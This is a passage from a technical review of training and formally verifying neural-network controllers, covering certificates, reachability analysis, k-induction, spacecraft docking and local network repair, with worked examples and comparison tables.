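The shares follow from the formulas for h that Shakhesi and colleagues print. For the cart, the share refers to the pole's angle and angular velocity. The safe set limits only these two variables, and the equations for them contain neither the cart's position nor its speed. The cart example is therefore effectively a two-variable problem and weak evidence that the method scales to four variables. Shakhesi and colleagues report no success rate over repeated runs.

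The proof shows that every state in the certified set has some safe action. The neural controller only helps to train h, and the proof doesn't cover it either. In use, an optimiser picks the safe action closest to the output of an ordinary controller. Shakhesi and colleagues chose this design because a controller that meets the condition at every state would need far more samples. The design avoids much of the problem of satisfying several properties with one network, but the optimiser has to run at every time step.

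### Two-stage training with a growing region

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, verify the controller itself. They argue that training on counterexamples works only when the controller and Lyapunov function already nearly satisfy the conditions, so they add an earlier stage to bring both to that point.

That stage uses a theorem by Zubov about a Lyapunov function W that equals 0 at the target and rises to 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. One way to construct W is to add up a power of the distance from the target along the whole run and map the total into the range from 0 to 1. Runs that never converge have an infinite total and get the value 1.

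For example, the system dx/dt = −x + x³ converges to 0 when it starts at |x| < 1 and diverges when |x| > 1. Adding up the squared distance from 0 along a trajectory and applying tanh to the total gives W(x) = x²/(2 − x²), which is 0.14 at x = 0.5, 0.68 at x = 0.9 and exactly 1 at x = 1. W therefore shows how close a state is to the edge of the region that converges to 0.

During training, the method uses the current V as an estimate of W. It draws some samples where V is clearly below 1 and others where V is close to 1, to cover both sides of the estimated edge. Random sampling would rarely cover both sides in higher dimensions. For the cart and pole, the final region fills less than 1% of the box used for training. The method also simulates runs from inside the region and enlarges the box to contain the runs that converge.

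The next stage searches for violations with a gradient-based falsifier and retrains on the worst ones. Li and colleagues ran the whole process five times per system.

| System | State variables | Strongest check passed by all five runs | Earlier certified-training method | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks, including a pendulum | 2 | Proof | 2 to 5 of 5 runs succeeded | 15–51 minutes |
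| Cart and pole | 4 | Proof | 1 of 5 | 2.1 hours |
| Three aircraft models | 6 | Falsifier found no violation | 4 of 5 on two of the models | 4.8–5.1 hours |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | Simulated runs converged | – | 1.3 hours |

Li and colleagues report a 100% success rate for every system, but the evidence differs widely between systems. They fully proved stability only for the systems with two or four variables. For one six-variable system, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, they proved only that runs starting in a smaller set never leave it, and this took about 58 hours. For the 12-variable quadrotor, the falsifier still found violations after long retraining, even though more than a million simulated runs converged.

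Tests with parts of the method removed show what the counterexamples contribute. On the cart and pole, training on counterexamples alone never succeeded, even by the weakest test, simulated runs. The first stage alone produced controllers whose simulated runs all converged, but the falsifier always found violations. Both stages together led to a proof every time. When random sampling replaced the special sampling, nothing succeeded. The planar quadrotor results followed the same pattern, except that the full method passed the falsifier but did not lead to a proof. Counterexamples were therefore necessary here, but they could not produce a certifiable controller from a poor starting point.

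The certified regions were also much larger than those of earlier methods, more than 330 times as large for the cart and pole. The earlier methods work in discrete time and keep a fixed training box, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of any one change.

### Several agents or an extra performance requirement

The number of conditions grows when many controlled systems influence each other. In a platoon of vehicles, each driver or controller reacts to the vehicle ahead, and a small change in speed can grow into a stop-and-go wave further back. String stability means that disturbances don't grow as they pass along the chain. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each agent i its own Lyapunov function Vᵢ and require

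Vᵢ(next state) ≤ Σ γᵢⱼVⱼ + ψ|dᵢ|,

where the sum covers agent i and its neighbours, dᵢ is the disturbance and ψ is a constant. For each agent, the weights γᵢⱼ must add up to less than 1.

Suppose the bound on each vehicle's next V puts a weight of 0.5 on its own current V and 0.4 on that of the vehicle ahead. At each step, the largest V in the platoon is then at most 0.9 times its previous value plus ψd, where d is the largest disturbance. In the long run, it therefore stays below about 10ψd, however many vehicles there are.

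The full certificate holds only if every condition holds for every agent, but each condition involves only one agent and its neighbours, so the verifier can check many small problems instead of one large one. Training is harder to split up because Vⱼ also appears in the conditions of agent j's neighbours, so retraining it to fix agent j can break a condition for agent i. Retraining can't break the limit on the sum of the weights, because Zhou and colleagues rescale the weights to satisfy it by construction. Training therefore has one fewer condition to enforce.

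Zhou and colleagues also allow for errors in a learned model of the system by subtracting a margin δᵢ from the right-hand side. The margin must be at least the model's largest error multiplied by how fast Vᵢ can change. With no disturbance and every agent at its target, the right-hand side is then −δᵢ. Because Vᵢ can't be negative, the stricter condition must fail very close to the target, so a proof that uses it must leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. They trained certificates and controllers with counterexamples and tested the approach in simulations of platoons with human and automated drivers, drone formations and microgrids.

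Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, combine forward invariance with a performance requirement. Their pendulum has two state variables, and its controller has two more. A disturbance acts on the motor. The controller must keep the system in a certified region and also limit how strongly the disturbance moves the pendulum. For the second requirement they use a function V of the state and require at every step

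V(next state) − V(x) ≤ 100²d² − e²,

where d is the disturbance and e² is the sum of the squared angle and squared speed. Added over a whole run that starts at rest, this limits the total of e² to 10,000 times the total of d².

The training loss represents "and" between two conditions as the smaller of two numbers, each positive when its condition holds. The loss at a sampled point therefore depends only on the condition with the smaller number there. This prevents a large positive number for one condition from hiding a violation of the other, but the loss doesn't penalize a decline in the better condition until its number becomes the smaller one. Other loss terms add points found by a falsifier and reward a larger region.

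A second experiment replaces the disturbance with an unknown error of up to 25% in the motor's action. The table gives the certified area in terms of angle and angular velocity, with the total time in brackets.

| Method | Area with a disturbance | Area with an uncertain motor |
|---|---|---|
| Classical analysis with matrix inequalities | 0.16 (2 seconds) | 0.80 (2 seconds) |
| α,β-CROWN, no further training | 8.2 (9 minutes) | 6.0 (21 minutes) |
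| Training the certificate only | 10.8 (36 minutes) | 7.1 (106 minutes) |
| Training controller and certificate | 12.5 (32 minutes) | 8.1 (115 minutes) |

Most of the improvement over the classical analysis came from the verifier, which in the first experiment certified a region 51 times as large for the same controller. Training the controller and certificate then enlarged that region by about half. Training started from a controller and certificate that already worked, and Junnarkar and colleagues report no success rate over repeated runs. They also don't train for either condition alone, so it isn't clear how much smaller the certified region is when both are required.

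### Training on the verifier's bounds

The methods described so far train on points, but the verifier has to prove that the conditions hold over whole boxes. α,β-CROWN computes a lower bound on each condition's value and splits any box where the bound isn't positive. One network can have much looser bounds than another, even if both give the same outputs everywhere.

For example, take the function

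g(x) = 0.1 + w max(0, x) − w max(0, x)

for x between −1 and 1, where the two ReLUs belong to separate neurons. The terms cancel, so g is always 0.1, and the condition g > 0 holds for every w. The verifier replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. On this interval, max(0, x) lies between x/2 and (x + 1)/2. Using the lower line for the positive term and the upper line for the negative one gives

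g(x) ≥ 0.1 + wx/2 − w(x + 1)/2 = 0.1 − w/2.

With w = 5 the bound is −2.4, so the verifier can't yet prove the condition. Splitting the interval at zero makes the proof possible, because each ReLU is exactly linear on either side. But a large network may need an enormous number of splits.

Training on counterexamples can't reduce w here because there are none, and every sampled point already has zero loss. Certified training minimises max(0, −bound), which is max(0, w/2 − 0.1) in this example. The gradient lowers w until the bound reaches zero at w = 0.2, and any smaller w gives a proof without splitting. This works because the bound is computed by adding and multiplying the network's weights, so a training program can calculate how the bound changes with each weight, whereas an ordinary logic solver doesn't provide this gradient.

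The loss can sum the bounds for several conditions, as in ART, but here the conditions involve a controller, a certificate and the system's dynamics. The tutorial by Li and colleagues recommends splitting a box during training when its bound stays negative. Certified training can also restart a loop that has stalled because an incomplete verifier rejects a valid certificate. It can't resolve a real conflict between conditions, because a sound bound is never positive where no action satisfies them all.

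The tutorial still keeps a loss term for counterexamples as an extra safeguard. The same function shows why this term helps. If its constant were −0.1 instead of 0.1, the condition would fail everywhere, and with w = 5 the bound would be −2.6. The loose bound accounts for 2.5 of that shortfall and the real violation for only 0.1, so training could mostly adjust w. A counterexample has a loss of exactly 0.1, which depends only on the constant. Splitting the boxes also makes real violations easier to find, since each search covers a smaller area.

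Li and colleagues report that a planar quadrotor's controller was five times faster to verify after certified training than after training on counterexamples. On the cart and pole, however, the earlier certified-training method succeeded in only one of five runs, while the two-stage method succeeded in all five using counterexamples. This comparison suggests that certified training doesn't remove the need for a good starting point, though it may make a nearly correct controller easier to verify. Adding certified training to the two-stage method, with nothing else changed, would test this directly.

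### When training succeeds on the samples but verification fails

If the verifier finds a violation, the loop can retrain on it, as Shakhesi and colleagues do until they reach a time limit. With certificates, the verifier can instead prove the conditions for a smaller region without changing the network, which was not an option for the aircraft networks.

In their two-stage method, Li and colleagues adjust two levels of V, a lower c₁ and a higher c₂, during verification. They require V to fall wherever it lies between these levels, and runs not to leave the surrounding box. They leave out the area below c₁ because small violations are unavoidable close to the target, but a run that enters this area stays there. In the systems with a full proof, this area makes up less than 0.1% of the certified region. When the verifier finds a violation, it moves whichever level is closer to the value of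 V there, so that the violation falls outside the range. Both conditions then cover fewer states, so every box already proved remains proved.

Suppose V = x² for the earlier system dx/dt = −x + x³, with c₁ = 0.01 and c₂ = 2.25. A violation at x = 1.2 has V = 1.44, which is closer to c₂, so the rule lowers c₂ to just below 1.44. Further violations lower it towards 1, the true edge of the region of attraction. But if the first violation were at x = 1.05, V would be about 1.10, which is closer to c₁. Raising c₁ to that value would discard the whole valid region and leave only states that violate the condition, so verification would fail. The method makes this less likely by searching the box with the worst bound first, and retraining should already have removed most violations far from the two levels.

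Junnarkar and colleagues instead repeat the verification with different region sizes, halving the range of possible sizes each time. Before each proof attempt, they run a falsifier, which can rule out the size with less computation. After training in the disturbance experiment, the falsifier found no violation in a region of area 13.1, but α,β-CROWN could certify only an area of 12.5. They attribute the gap to looser bounds on the more complex trained certificate.

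With disturbances, a smaller region can be harder to certify. Suppose the next state is 0.9x + d, with d between −0.1 and 0.1. The region |x| ≤ 2 is forward invariant because the next state has magnitude at most 1.9, but |x| ≤ 0.5 is not, because the state can move from 0.5 to 0.55. Shrinking the region makes the performance condition easier to satisfy but can break forward invariance, so any boxes already proved for invariance need to be checked again.

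A smaller certified region is useful only if it still contains every state the controller has to start from. In Zhao and colleagues' car example, the specification includes these starting states. If the region no longer covers them, the designer has to retrain the networks or accept a weaker specification.

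## Controllers retrained until their behaviour over time could be verified

A certificate lets the verifier check one state at a time, but the designer first has to find a function that meets all the certificate's conditions. Most of the methods below instead follow the closed loop through time. The verifier works out where the system could be after each step, up to a number of steps called the horizon, and the designer retrains the controller until all of those states are safe. Each extra step adds a condition on the same weights, so training for step 20 could undo the proof for step 10, just as training for a new property could make the controller violate an old one.

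### Reachability analysis and k-induction

Reachability analysis, which ReachECO also uses, encloses every state the system can reach at each step, usually in a box, and starts the next step from that box. If no box contains an unsafe state, every run is safe up to the horizon. Otherwise the result is "unknown", because a box may also contain states that no run reaches.

These extra states make the error grow with the horizon. Suppose a system with two state variables rotates its state by 45 degrees around the origin and shrinks it to 0.8 times its size in every step. Start with the square from −1 to 1 in both variables. After one step, the true set is a smaller, tilted square whose corners reach 0.8 × √2 ≈ 1.13. The smallest upright box around it runs from −1.13 to 1.13 and is larger than the original square, even though every state has moved towards the origin. After 20 steps, the box extends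 to 11.8, while every true state is within 0.02 of the origin.

Computing several steps together reduces this error. Two steps of the same system turn the square by 90 degrees and shrink it, so it is upright again and a box drawn after every second step fits exactly. But the formula for two steps contains two copies of the controller, and the formula for 20 steps contains 20, so computing more steps together takes far more time and memory. Neural networks add another error, because the straight lines that bound each ReLU move further apart as the box grows.

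k-induction can prove that a rule holds forever. It shows that the rule holds for the first k steps, and that it must hold again after any k consecutive states that obey it. A larger k helps because it excludes situations that no real run produces. For example, a car driving fast one metre from a wall hasn't hit it yet, but will at the next step, so a proof with k = 1 fails. If the controller always brakes earlier, no sequence of five safe steps ends in that situation, and k = 5 may succeed. The query then contains five copies of the controller.

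### The spacecraft-docking case

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, trained a network to steer one spacecraft to another in two dimensions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions in simulation and adjusts its weights to earn more reward. The spacecraft must eventually enter a square docking area with 0.7-metre sides. Its speed must also stay below 0.2 metres per second plus an allowance that grows with distance and reaches about 0.05 metres per second at 25 metres.

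The first network, from an earlier benchmark, had two hidden layers of 256 units. The verifier, Marabou, took a long time on it and in many regions found counterexamples for every k tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft starts almost at rest about 0.7 metres from the target, moves steadily away and turns back only after many steps.

Mandal and colleagues treated such counterexamples as a reason to redesign the controller and its training, rather than adding them to the training data as a train-and-verify loop would have done.

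| | First controller | Redesigned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 2 layers of 256 tanh units | 2 layers of 20 ReLUs |
| Starting positions in training | Within 150 metres | Within 5 metres |
| Docking distance in training | 0.5 metres | 0.25 metres |
| Inputs | Position, velocity, speed and speed limit | Position and velocity |
| Distance used in the reward | Straight line | Sum of the distances along the two axes |

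They trained the new network and proved that, from each state, the distance |x| + |y|, the speed, or both will have fallen by more than a fixed ε after some number of steps k. The speed here is the sum of the absolute values of the two velocity components.

The property needs the second number because a spacecraft that is moving away has to stop before it can return. Suppose it is 1 metre from the target, drifting outwards at 0.2 metres per step, and its thrusters change its velocity by 0.1 per step towards the target. Over the next six steps its distance is 1.2, 1.3, 1.3, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.7 metres. The distance takes six steps to fall below its starting value, but the speed falls after one step.

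Along each axis, the check covered positions up to 25 metres from the target and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second. Mandal and colleagues began with 25 regions and split those where the check timed out, ending with 71. Marabou proved the property in all of them, with k between 1 and 12, an average of 5 and a median of 3. Regions close to the target were harder to verify. Half of the 71 took less than two seconds, and the slowest took 72 minutes.

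The property can't hold for a spacecraft at rest exactly on the target, because neither number can fall below zero. The proof therefore has to exclude that state. Excluding the docking area would be natural, but the report doesn't mention any exception.

Even with that exception, the property doesn't guarantee that the spacecraft arrives, only that it will move closer at some point, since its speed can't keep falling forever. The distance could then rise again. For example, a spacecraft on an elongated orbit around the target would slow down as it moved away and then come closer again, so it could satisfy the property forever without docking. Mandal and colleagues note that they would also have to prove that a spacecraft that has begun to approach gets closer by more than ε within k steps, which they left for future work.

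They also didn't use k-induction to prove that the controller obeys the speed limit, and they may have made the limit harder to keep by removing it from the network's inputs. They expected that input to cause irregular paths, which would complicate the docking proof. The reward still penalised speeding, but they don't report whether the new controller breaks the limit more often than the first one, so the case doesn't show whether retraining for one requirement damaged the other.

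Mandal and colleagues showed that redesigning a controller that fails a check can produce one that passes. Because they made all the changes together, their results don't show which one mattered. The smaller network may explain the faster verification, and the new reward may explain the more direct paths. A controlled comparison would have to change one thing at a time and train several networks of each design, since a single training run may succeed or fail by chance.

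Reachability analysis failed on the same problem. In one attempt, Mandal and colleagues divided a range of positions and velocities into cells and drew an arrow from each cell to every cell the spacecraft could enter next. If the arrows formed no cycles and never left the range, the spacecraft would have to dock. But the states in cell B that the spacecraft can reach from cell A may not be the ones that lead to cell C, so the arrows can show a path from A to C that no real run follows. These false paths formed cycles even with smaller cells, and every cell had a path out of the range.

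### Proving safety and arrival together

The group's most complete results came from certificates. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, a companion paper that appeared shortly before the docking report, combine Lyapunov and barrier conditions in one function V:

- V is at most β at every starting state.
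- V is at least α at every unsafe state, where α is greater than β.
- Wherever V is at most β and the spacecraft has not docked, V falls by at least ε in the next step.

If V starts at or below β, it can't rise to α, so the run stays safe. V also has a minimum, so it can't fall forever, and the run has to reach the goal. For example, if β = 1, the minimum is 0 and ε = 0.01, the spacecraft docks within 100 steps. This closes the gap left by the k-induction proof, because the same number, V, has to fall at every step.

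Mandal and colleagues make training easier by fixing V at a high value in the unsafe set and a low value in the goal. The condition for unsafe states then holds whatever the network's weights are, so retraining for the other two conditions can't break it. The docking report describes a version that trains the controller and the certificate together, adds the verifier's counterexamples to the training data with extra weight, and repeats until the verifier finds no more. It states that such certificates can prove both docking and compliance with the speed limit. The companion paper covers larger ranges of states with a series of certificates that are trained separately and verified jointly.

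### Lengthening the verified horizon

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, designed their training around the risk that a longer horizon undoes earlier guarantees. They start with a controller from ordinary safe reinforcement learning and divide the starting states into small boxes. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, they then do the following:

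1. Enclose the states that each starting box could lead to after k steps.
2. If any enclosure touches an unsafe state, train on the usual reward plus a penalty for the overlap. Repeat this until no enclosure does, or until a set number of rounds has passed.
3. Store the starting boxes whose enclosures come close to an unsafe state at step k. Training for later steps keeps penalising any overlap at the stored step.

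This resembles keeping old counterexamples, except that it also stores boxes that are only narrowly safe. The penalty makes new violations at earlier steps less likely but doesn't rule them out, so Wu and colleagues verify the whole horizon again at the end. They group the failing starting boxes by type of violation and fine-tune a separate copy of the controller for each group. In use, the starting state determines which controller steers the whole run.

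Training over long horizons also uses a lot of memory, because it has to trace the effect of each weight through every copy of the controller. Incremental verification reduces memory use by dividing the horizon into segments. Each segment starts from the box at the end of the previous one, and training traces effects only through the last segment. In the lane-following task with a horizon of 20 steps, 20 passes of training on one starting box took 24.8 seconds with this method and 185.5 seconds without it. At 5 steps there was almost no difference. As in the rotation example, the boxes between segments can add error, but Wu and colleagues expect training to keep them tight.

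They compared their method with five existing methods for safe reinforcement learning, none of which trains on a verifier's bounds. The last two columns of the table give the best result from any of the five, so different entries may come from different methods.

| Task | State variables | Steps proved for all starting boxes | Controllers | Best earlier method: steps for all boxes | Best earlier method: boxes proved for the full horizon |
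|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 1 | 8 | 99.8% |
| Car among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 2 | 13 | 82.6% |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 4 | 14 | 60.4% |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 2 | 8 | 57.1% |
| Three-dimensional quadrotor | 12 | 15 | More than 1 | 4 | 41.1% |

Counting only the steps proved for every starting box makes the gap between the methods in lane following look larger than it is. One earlier method could prove only 7 steps for every box, but it proved all 80 for 99.8% of them. The new method proved all 80 for every box, but its average reward was 214, against 326 to 383 for the earlier methods. On the quadrotors, the gap in proofs was much larger, and the new method's reward was similar to that of most earlier methods.

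The new controllers also had no violations in 500-step simulations from ten million sampled starting states. In the three-dimensional task, even the safest earlier method had violations from nearly 12% of the sampled states.

Each task combines several safety requirements, such as limits on speed or angle and the avoidance of five obstacles. Lane following was the only task in which a single network satisfied them all for every starting state. Before Wu and colleagues added more controllers, one network covered 97.6% of the starting boxes for the planar quadrotor with fixed obstacles, 96.9% with moving obstacles and 74.7% for the three-dimensional quadrotor. A larger network or longer training might have covered the remaining boxes without extra controllers.

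The proofs cover only short periods of real time. A quadrotor step lasts 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps take one second and 15 steps take 0.3 seconds. The proofs also apply to small neural networks that approximate the physics, with two hidden layers of 6 to 16 ReLUs, and don't cover the error in that approximation. The docking controller also ran only in simulation, although GE Aerospace Research and the US Air Force helped develop its benchmark. None of the studies in this section describes a controller in service.

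The comparison with earlier methods is stronger evidence than the docking case because it used the same tasks and checks for every method. Wu and colleagues separately tested the effects of incremental verification and of using several controllers, but not the effect of the stored boxes. Repeating the training without these boxes and counting how many earlier steps lose their proofs would show how often a longer horizon undoes earlier guarantees.

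### Training on enclosures without a reward

*Verification in the Loop* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) had already used enclosures to train controllers that must reach a goal without entering an unsafe set. One version of the method scores a controller by how far its enclosures stay from the unsafe set and how much they overlap with the goal. It then changes the weights slightly in opposite directions, recomputes the enclosures and uses the difference in scores to update the weights.

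In a cruise-control task, this produced a linear controller with two weights after about 60 updates. Wang and colleagues proved that it was safe and reached the goal from every starting state within 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. A small neural network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in 99.8% of simulated runs, but its enclosures grew so quickly after about ten steps that the verifier could prove neither property.

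They also trained a network with two hidden neurons to control an oscillator over 15 steps. With the distance-based scores, the controller was proved safe from all starting states, but it was proved to reach the goal from only 60% of the starting set. An enclosure can overlap the goal even if some of the runs inside it miss, so proving arrival requires a further search for starting states whose runs all reach the goal.

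The method failed when Wang and colleagues tried to train a neural network for cruise control over a longer horizon of 75 steps. The enclosures became so loose that small changes in the weights no longer affected them, so training had no indication of how to adjust the weights. The researchers attribute this to the task, which requires the car to brake before the unsafe set and then accelerate towards the goal, so the action has to change sharply with the state.

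They used a neural network for the first 6 steps, to avoid the unsafe set, and a linear controller for the next 50, to reach the goal. The linear controller starts from the network's last enclosure. Since the two controllers share no weights, training the linear controller to reach the goal can't invalidate the proof for the first 6 steps. This avoids the conflict between the two requirements but doesn't show that one neural network could meet both over the longer horizon.

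Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, compute the gradient of the enclosures directly instead of trying out changes to the weights. Relaxed verification is a fast check with looser bounds, and training aims for a controller that passes even this check. On the oscillator, their method took 45 seconds, compared with 188 seconds when they ran the 2021 method.

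The training loss is a weighted sum of terms that reward progress towards the goal and penalise large enclosures and overlap with obstacles. In one task, a simple vehicle has to pass two obstacles. A linear controller avoided both in sampled runs, but one of its enclosures overlapped an obstacle. A neural network with 64 hidden neurons kept all 24 enclosures clear of the obstacles.

Chaudhury and colleagues then trained two networks for another route, with a weight on enclosure size of 4 for one and 0.05 for the other. The sampled runs were almost identical, but the enclosures were much tighter with the larger weight. Only the weight differed in training, so this comparison gives clearer evidence of its effect than the docking case gives for any of its changes, though it includes only one network for each weight.

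Another term encourages later enclosures to stop moving and growing. In one run, the enclosure after 23 steps lay inside the one after 22. The earlier box is therefore forward invariant, so a finite calculation guarantees that the vehicle stays inside it at all later times, even though enclosure errors normally grow with the horizon. But the box measured about 5.5 by 1.0 and the goal 1 by 1, so the result doesn't prove that the vehicle stays at the goal.

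A simplified quadrotor with six state variables avoided two obstacles over 20 steps, according to its enclosures. Its controller's training had no term for staying near the goal afterwards. Chaudhury and colleagues acknowledge that penalties don't guarantee a safe controller, and they use different weights for different tasks. They don't measure whether adding a term for one requirement makes another fail.

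### Training on abstract states

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) limits enclosure errors by changing the controller's inputs. It divides the range of possible states into boxes, called abstract states, and gives the network the bounds of the current box instead of the exact state. The controller therefore takes the same action everywhere in a box. To find where a box can lead, the verifier applies that action to the whole box and notes which boxes the result overlaps, without having to analyse the network's internal layers.

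The boxes and the possible moves between them form a finite graph that covers runs of any length. An ordinary model checker, a program that tests rules about sequences of states, can then prove that a controller always stays safe or always reaches its target. If a property fails, Jin and colleagues split the boxes where it fails and retrain the controller. A failure may be false because the graph can contain moves that no real run makes. Smaller boxes can remove those moves.

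The cell graph for spacecraft docking failed for this reason, whereas Trainify proved arrival in three tasks. Those tasks had only two state variables, while docking had four. Trainify also uses one action per box, which makes false moves less likely. The results don't show which difference mattered more.

Jin and colleagues tested Trainify controllers on six tasks with nine properties and proved all 16 combinations of network and property. For two of the tasks, the proofs cover only a limited number of steps. Another verifier proved 8 of the 16 combinations for controllers trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. It didn't support the property in six of the other eight cases, so the gap partly reflects differences between the verifiers. In simulations, however, the ordinary controllers violated properties in three cases and the Trainify controllers in none.

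Trainify is meant to continue until every property holds, but the experiments don't clearly show one network satisfying several properties at once. For the mountain-car task, Jin and colleagues list the same training time for both properties with the ordinary controller, but a different time for each with the Trainify controller. This suggests they trained the Trainify controller separately for each property. They also don't report how often a property failed after passing. Retraining can change the action in any box, whereas ReachECO changes only selected cells.

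## Methods that keep proved properties without retraining the whole network

Retraining can change a network's output anywhere, so the earlier proofs may no longer hold after each round. The methods below limit what can change. Some add a correction that acts only near a violation, some confine the weights to values that a proof already covers, and others move part of the safety task outside the network.

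### Patches near the violation

Within each linear region of a ReLU network, one formula gives the output, so adding another linear formula there can correct it. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, build such corrections with a method they call REASSURE. Given an input that violates a property, it works in four steps:

1. Find the linear region around the input, where the same ReLUs are on and off.
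2. Find the smallest linear correction that makes the property hold throughout that region. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard solvers handle quickly.
3. Build a small support network that outputs 1 inside the region and falls to 0 just outside it.
4. Use the support network to switch the correction on and off, and add the result to the original output.

Suppose a network with one input outputs 1.5 throughout the region from 1 to 2, where a property allows at most 1, so the correction is −0.5. The support network falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1/γ, and the designer chooses γ. With γ = 10, the correction fades out between 2 and 2.1. If the original output is still about 1.5 at x = 2.01, the correction lowers it there to about 1.05, which would break a second property that requires at least 1.2 from x = 2.01 onward. With γ = 100, the correction is already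 zero at 2.01 and both properties hold, but the output now rises by 0.5 over a distance of 0.01.

Fu and Li prove that, for a large enough γ, a patch doesn't change the output in any linear region that doesn't touch the patched one, so any property already proved over those regions still holds. In regions that touch the patched one, their guarantee covers only the property under repair, and the designer has to check any other property there again. They leave how large γ must be to future work.

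For a single property, a patch with a large enough γ never turns a correct region into an incorrect one. Each patch therefore reduces the number of violating regions. Because that number is finite, a loop that patches instead of retraining must end. Nobody has proved the same for a loop that retrains an ordinary network.

PRDNN, which Sotoudeh and Thakur introduced in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), changes the weights of only one layer. An unmodified copy of the network determines which ReLUs are on, and a second copy with the changed weights calculates the output. Because the on-off pattern is fixed, the output depends linearly on the changed weights, so a linear program can find weights that correct the violating regions. But the new weights also affect the outputs for all other inputs, so repairing one property can still break another.

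Fu and Li compared the two methods on one HorizontalCAS network. The property to repair requires the network to advise strong right when a nearby intruder comes from the left, and the network violated it in 87 linear regions. They also found 79 regions where the network correctly advised strong left for an intruder from the right, and counted how many of these each repair broke. The original network was 97.9% accurate on its training data.

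| Regions repaired | REASSURE: correct regions broken | PRDNN, first layer | PRDNN, last layer | REASSURE: accuracy | PRDNN, first layer | PRDNN, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 4% | 16% | 98.1% | 89.6% | 71.4% |
| 20 | 0% | 8% | 66% | 98.1% | 83.1% | 70.5% |
| 50 | 0% | 8% | 66% | 98.1% | 83.8% | 70.5% |
| 87 | 0% | 0% | 66% | 97.8% | 85.6% | 70.5% |

Both methods corrected every region they were given. The test is hard because the two properties require opposite turns, but it covers only one network and one pair of properties.

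Changing the last layer did much more damage than changing the first. Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, saw the same pattern in a small network that rotates points in a plane. They explain that the last layer can only rescale what earlier layers produce. Their method also changes one layer. It minimises the original loss while requiring the property to hold only at sampled inputs, so a verifier would still have to check the inputs between them.

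REASSURE adds about 66 parameters per repaired region to a network that starts with about 3,000. Repairing all 87 regions adds about 5,700 parameters, which nearly triples the network's size. PRDNN doubles the size however many regions it repairs, so REASSURE produces the smaller network for up to about 45 regions. Calculating all 87 repairs took 2.5 seconds with REASSURE and 26 seconds with PRDNN, which spent most of that time listing the corners of the regions.

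PRDNN's technique for finding linear regions doesn't scale beyond two input dimensions, so Fu and Li used another tool and chose HorizontalCAS, which has three inputs, over ACAS Xu, which has five. REASSURE also repaired digit classifiers with 784 inputs. For a photograph classifier with about 60 million parameters, Fu and Li attached the patch to a late hidden layer, which limited the patch to about 500,000 new parameters. A patch there is local in that layer's values but no longer in the input space, so it can affect inputs that look very different from the one being repaired.

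Fu and Li compared REASSURE with retraining on images but not on the aircraft network, and they didn't run a verifier between rounds. When there were up to 100 misclassified digits, retraining corrected them all and came within 0.2 points of REASSURE's accuracy, but it changed the outputs for other images more. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.3 points in Muraro's joint runs and by 0.1 points in REASSURE's full repair, but the networks and properties were different.

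### Certified regions for weight updates

A designer who wants to keep training can calculate beforehand how far each weight may move without breaking a property. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call this set of allowed weights a locally invariant domain. In its simplest form it is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Their method bounds the network's outputs over all the weights in the box together, and enlarges the box as far as it can while those bounds still prove the property. Training can then use any data and any algorithm, as long as it moves the weights back into the box whenever an update takes them outside.

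The earlier controller u = ax + b illustrates the method. Property B requires u ≤ 0 for x between 0 and 0.5. Start with a = 0 and b = −1, so that u is always −1. If a may change by up to α₁ and b by up to α₂, the highest possible output on this interval is

0.5α₁ + α₂ − 1,

so B holds throughout the box if 0.5α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1. The box with the largest area has α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0.5. Training for property A, which requires u ≥ 1 for x between 1 and 2, can't break B inside this box.

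But it can't satisfy A either, because the highest output in the box at x = 1 is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The controller a = 2, b = −1 satisfies both properties but lies outside the box. A box with α₁ = 2 and α₂ = 0 would contain it, even though that box has no area. So failing to satisfy a new property inside a certified region is not evidence that the two properties conflict.

The largest region may extend in unhelpful directions, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues shape it using measures of each weight's importance or some data from the next task. They also calculate several regions for the same network, since one may leave more room for the next task than another. When there are several earlier tasks, training has to stay where all their regions overlap. The overlap always contains the current weights, so it is never empty, but it can become too small for useful training.

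This prevents changes to shared weights from damaging a certified property. Unlike with gradient projection, the size of the training steps doesn't matter inside a certified region.

The guarantee limits the average of some measure, such as the error rate, over the data of an earlier task, so it is weaker than a proof for every input. It also has a small chance of being wrong because it is calculated from a finite sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that the method matched or outperformed methods without guarantees in tests on image recognition, hate-speech detection and adaptation to several languages.

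*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning and obtains a guarantee for every state when the number of states is finite. It requires labels showing which actions could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. SafeAdapt lists every state that has such an action, then calculates a box of weights for which the network's preferred action is safe in all of them. During training on a new task, it clips each weight to its limits after every update. The guarantee covers only the preferred action, not random actions that the network tries while learning.

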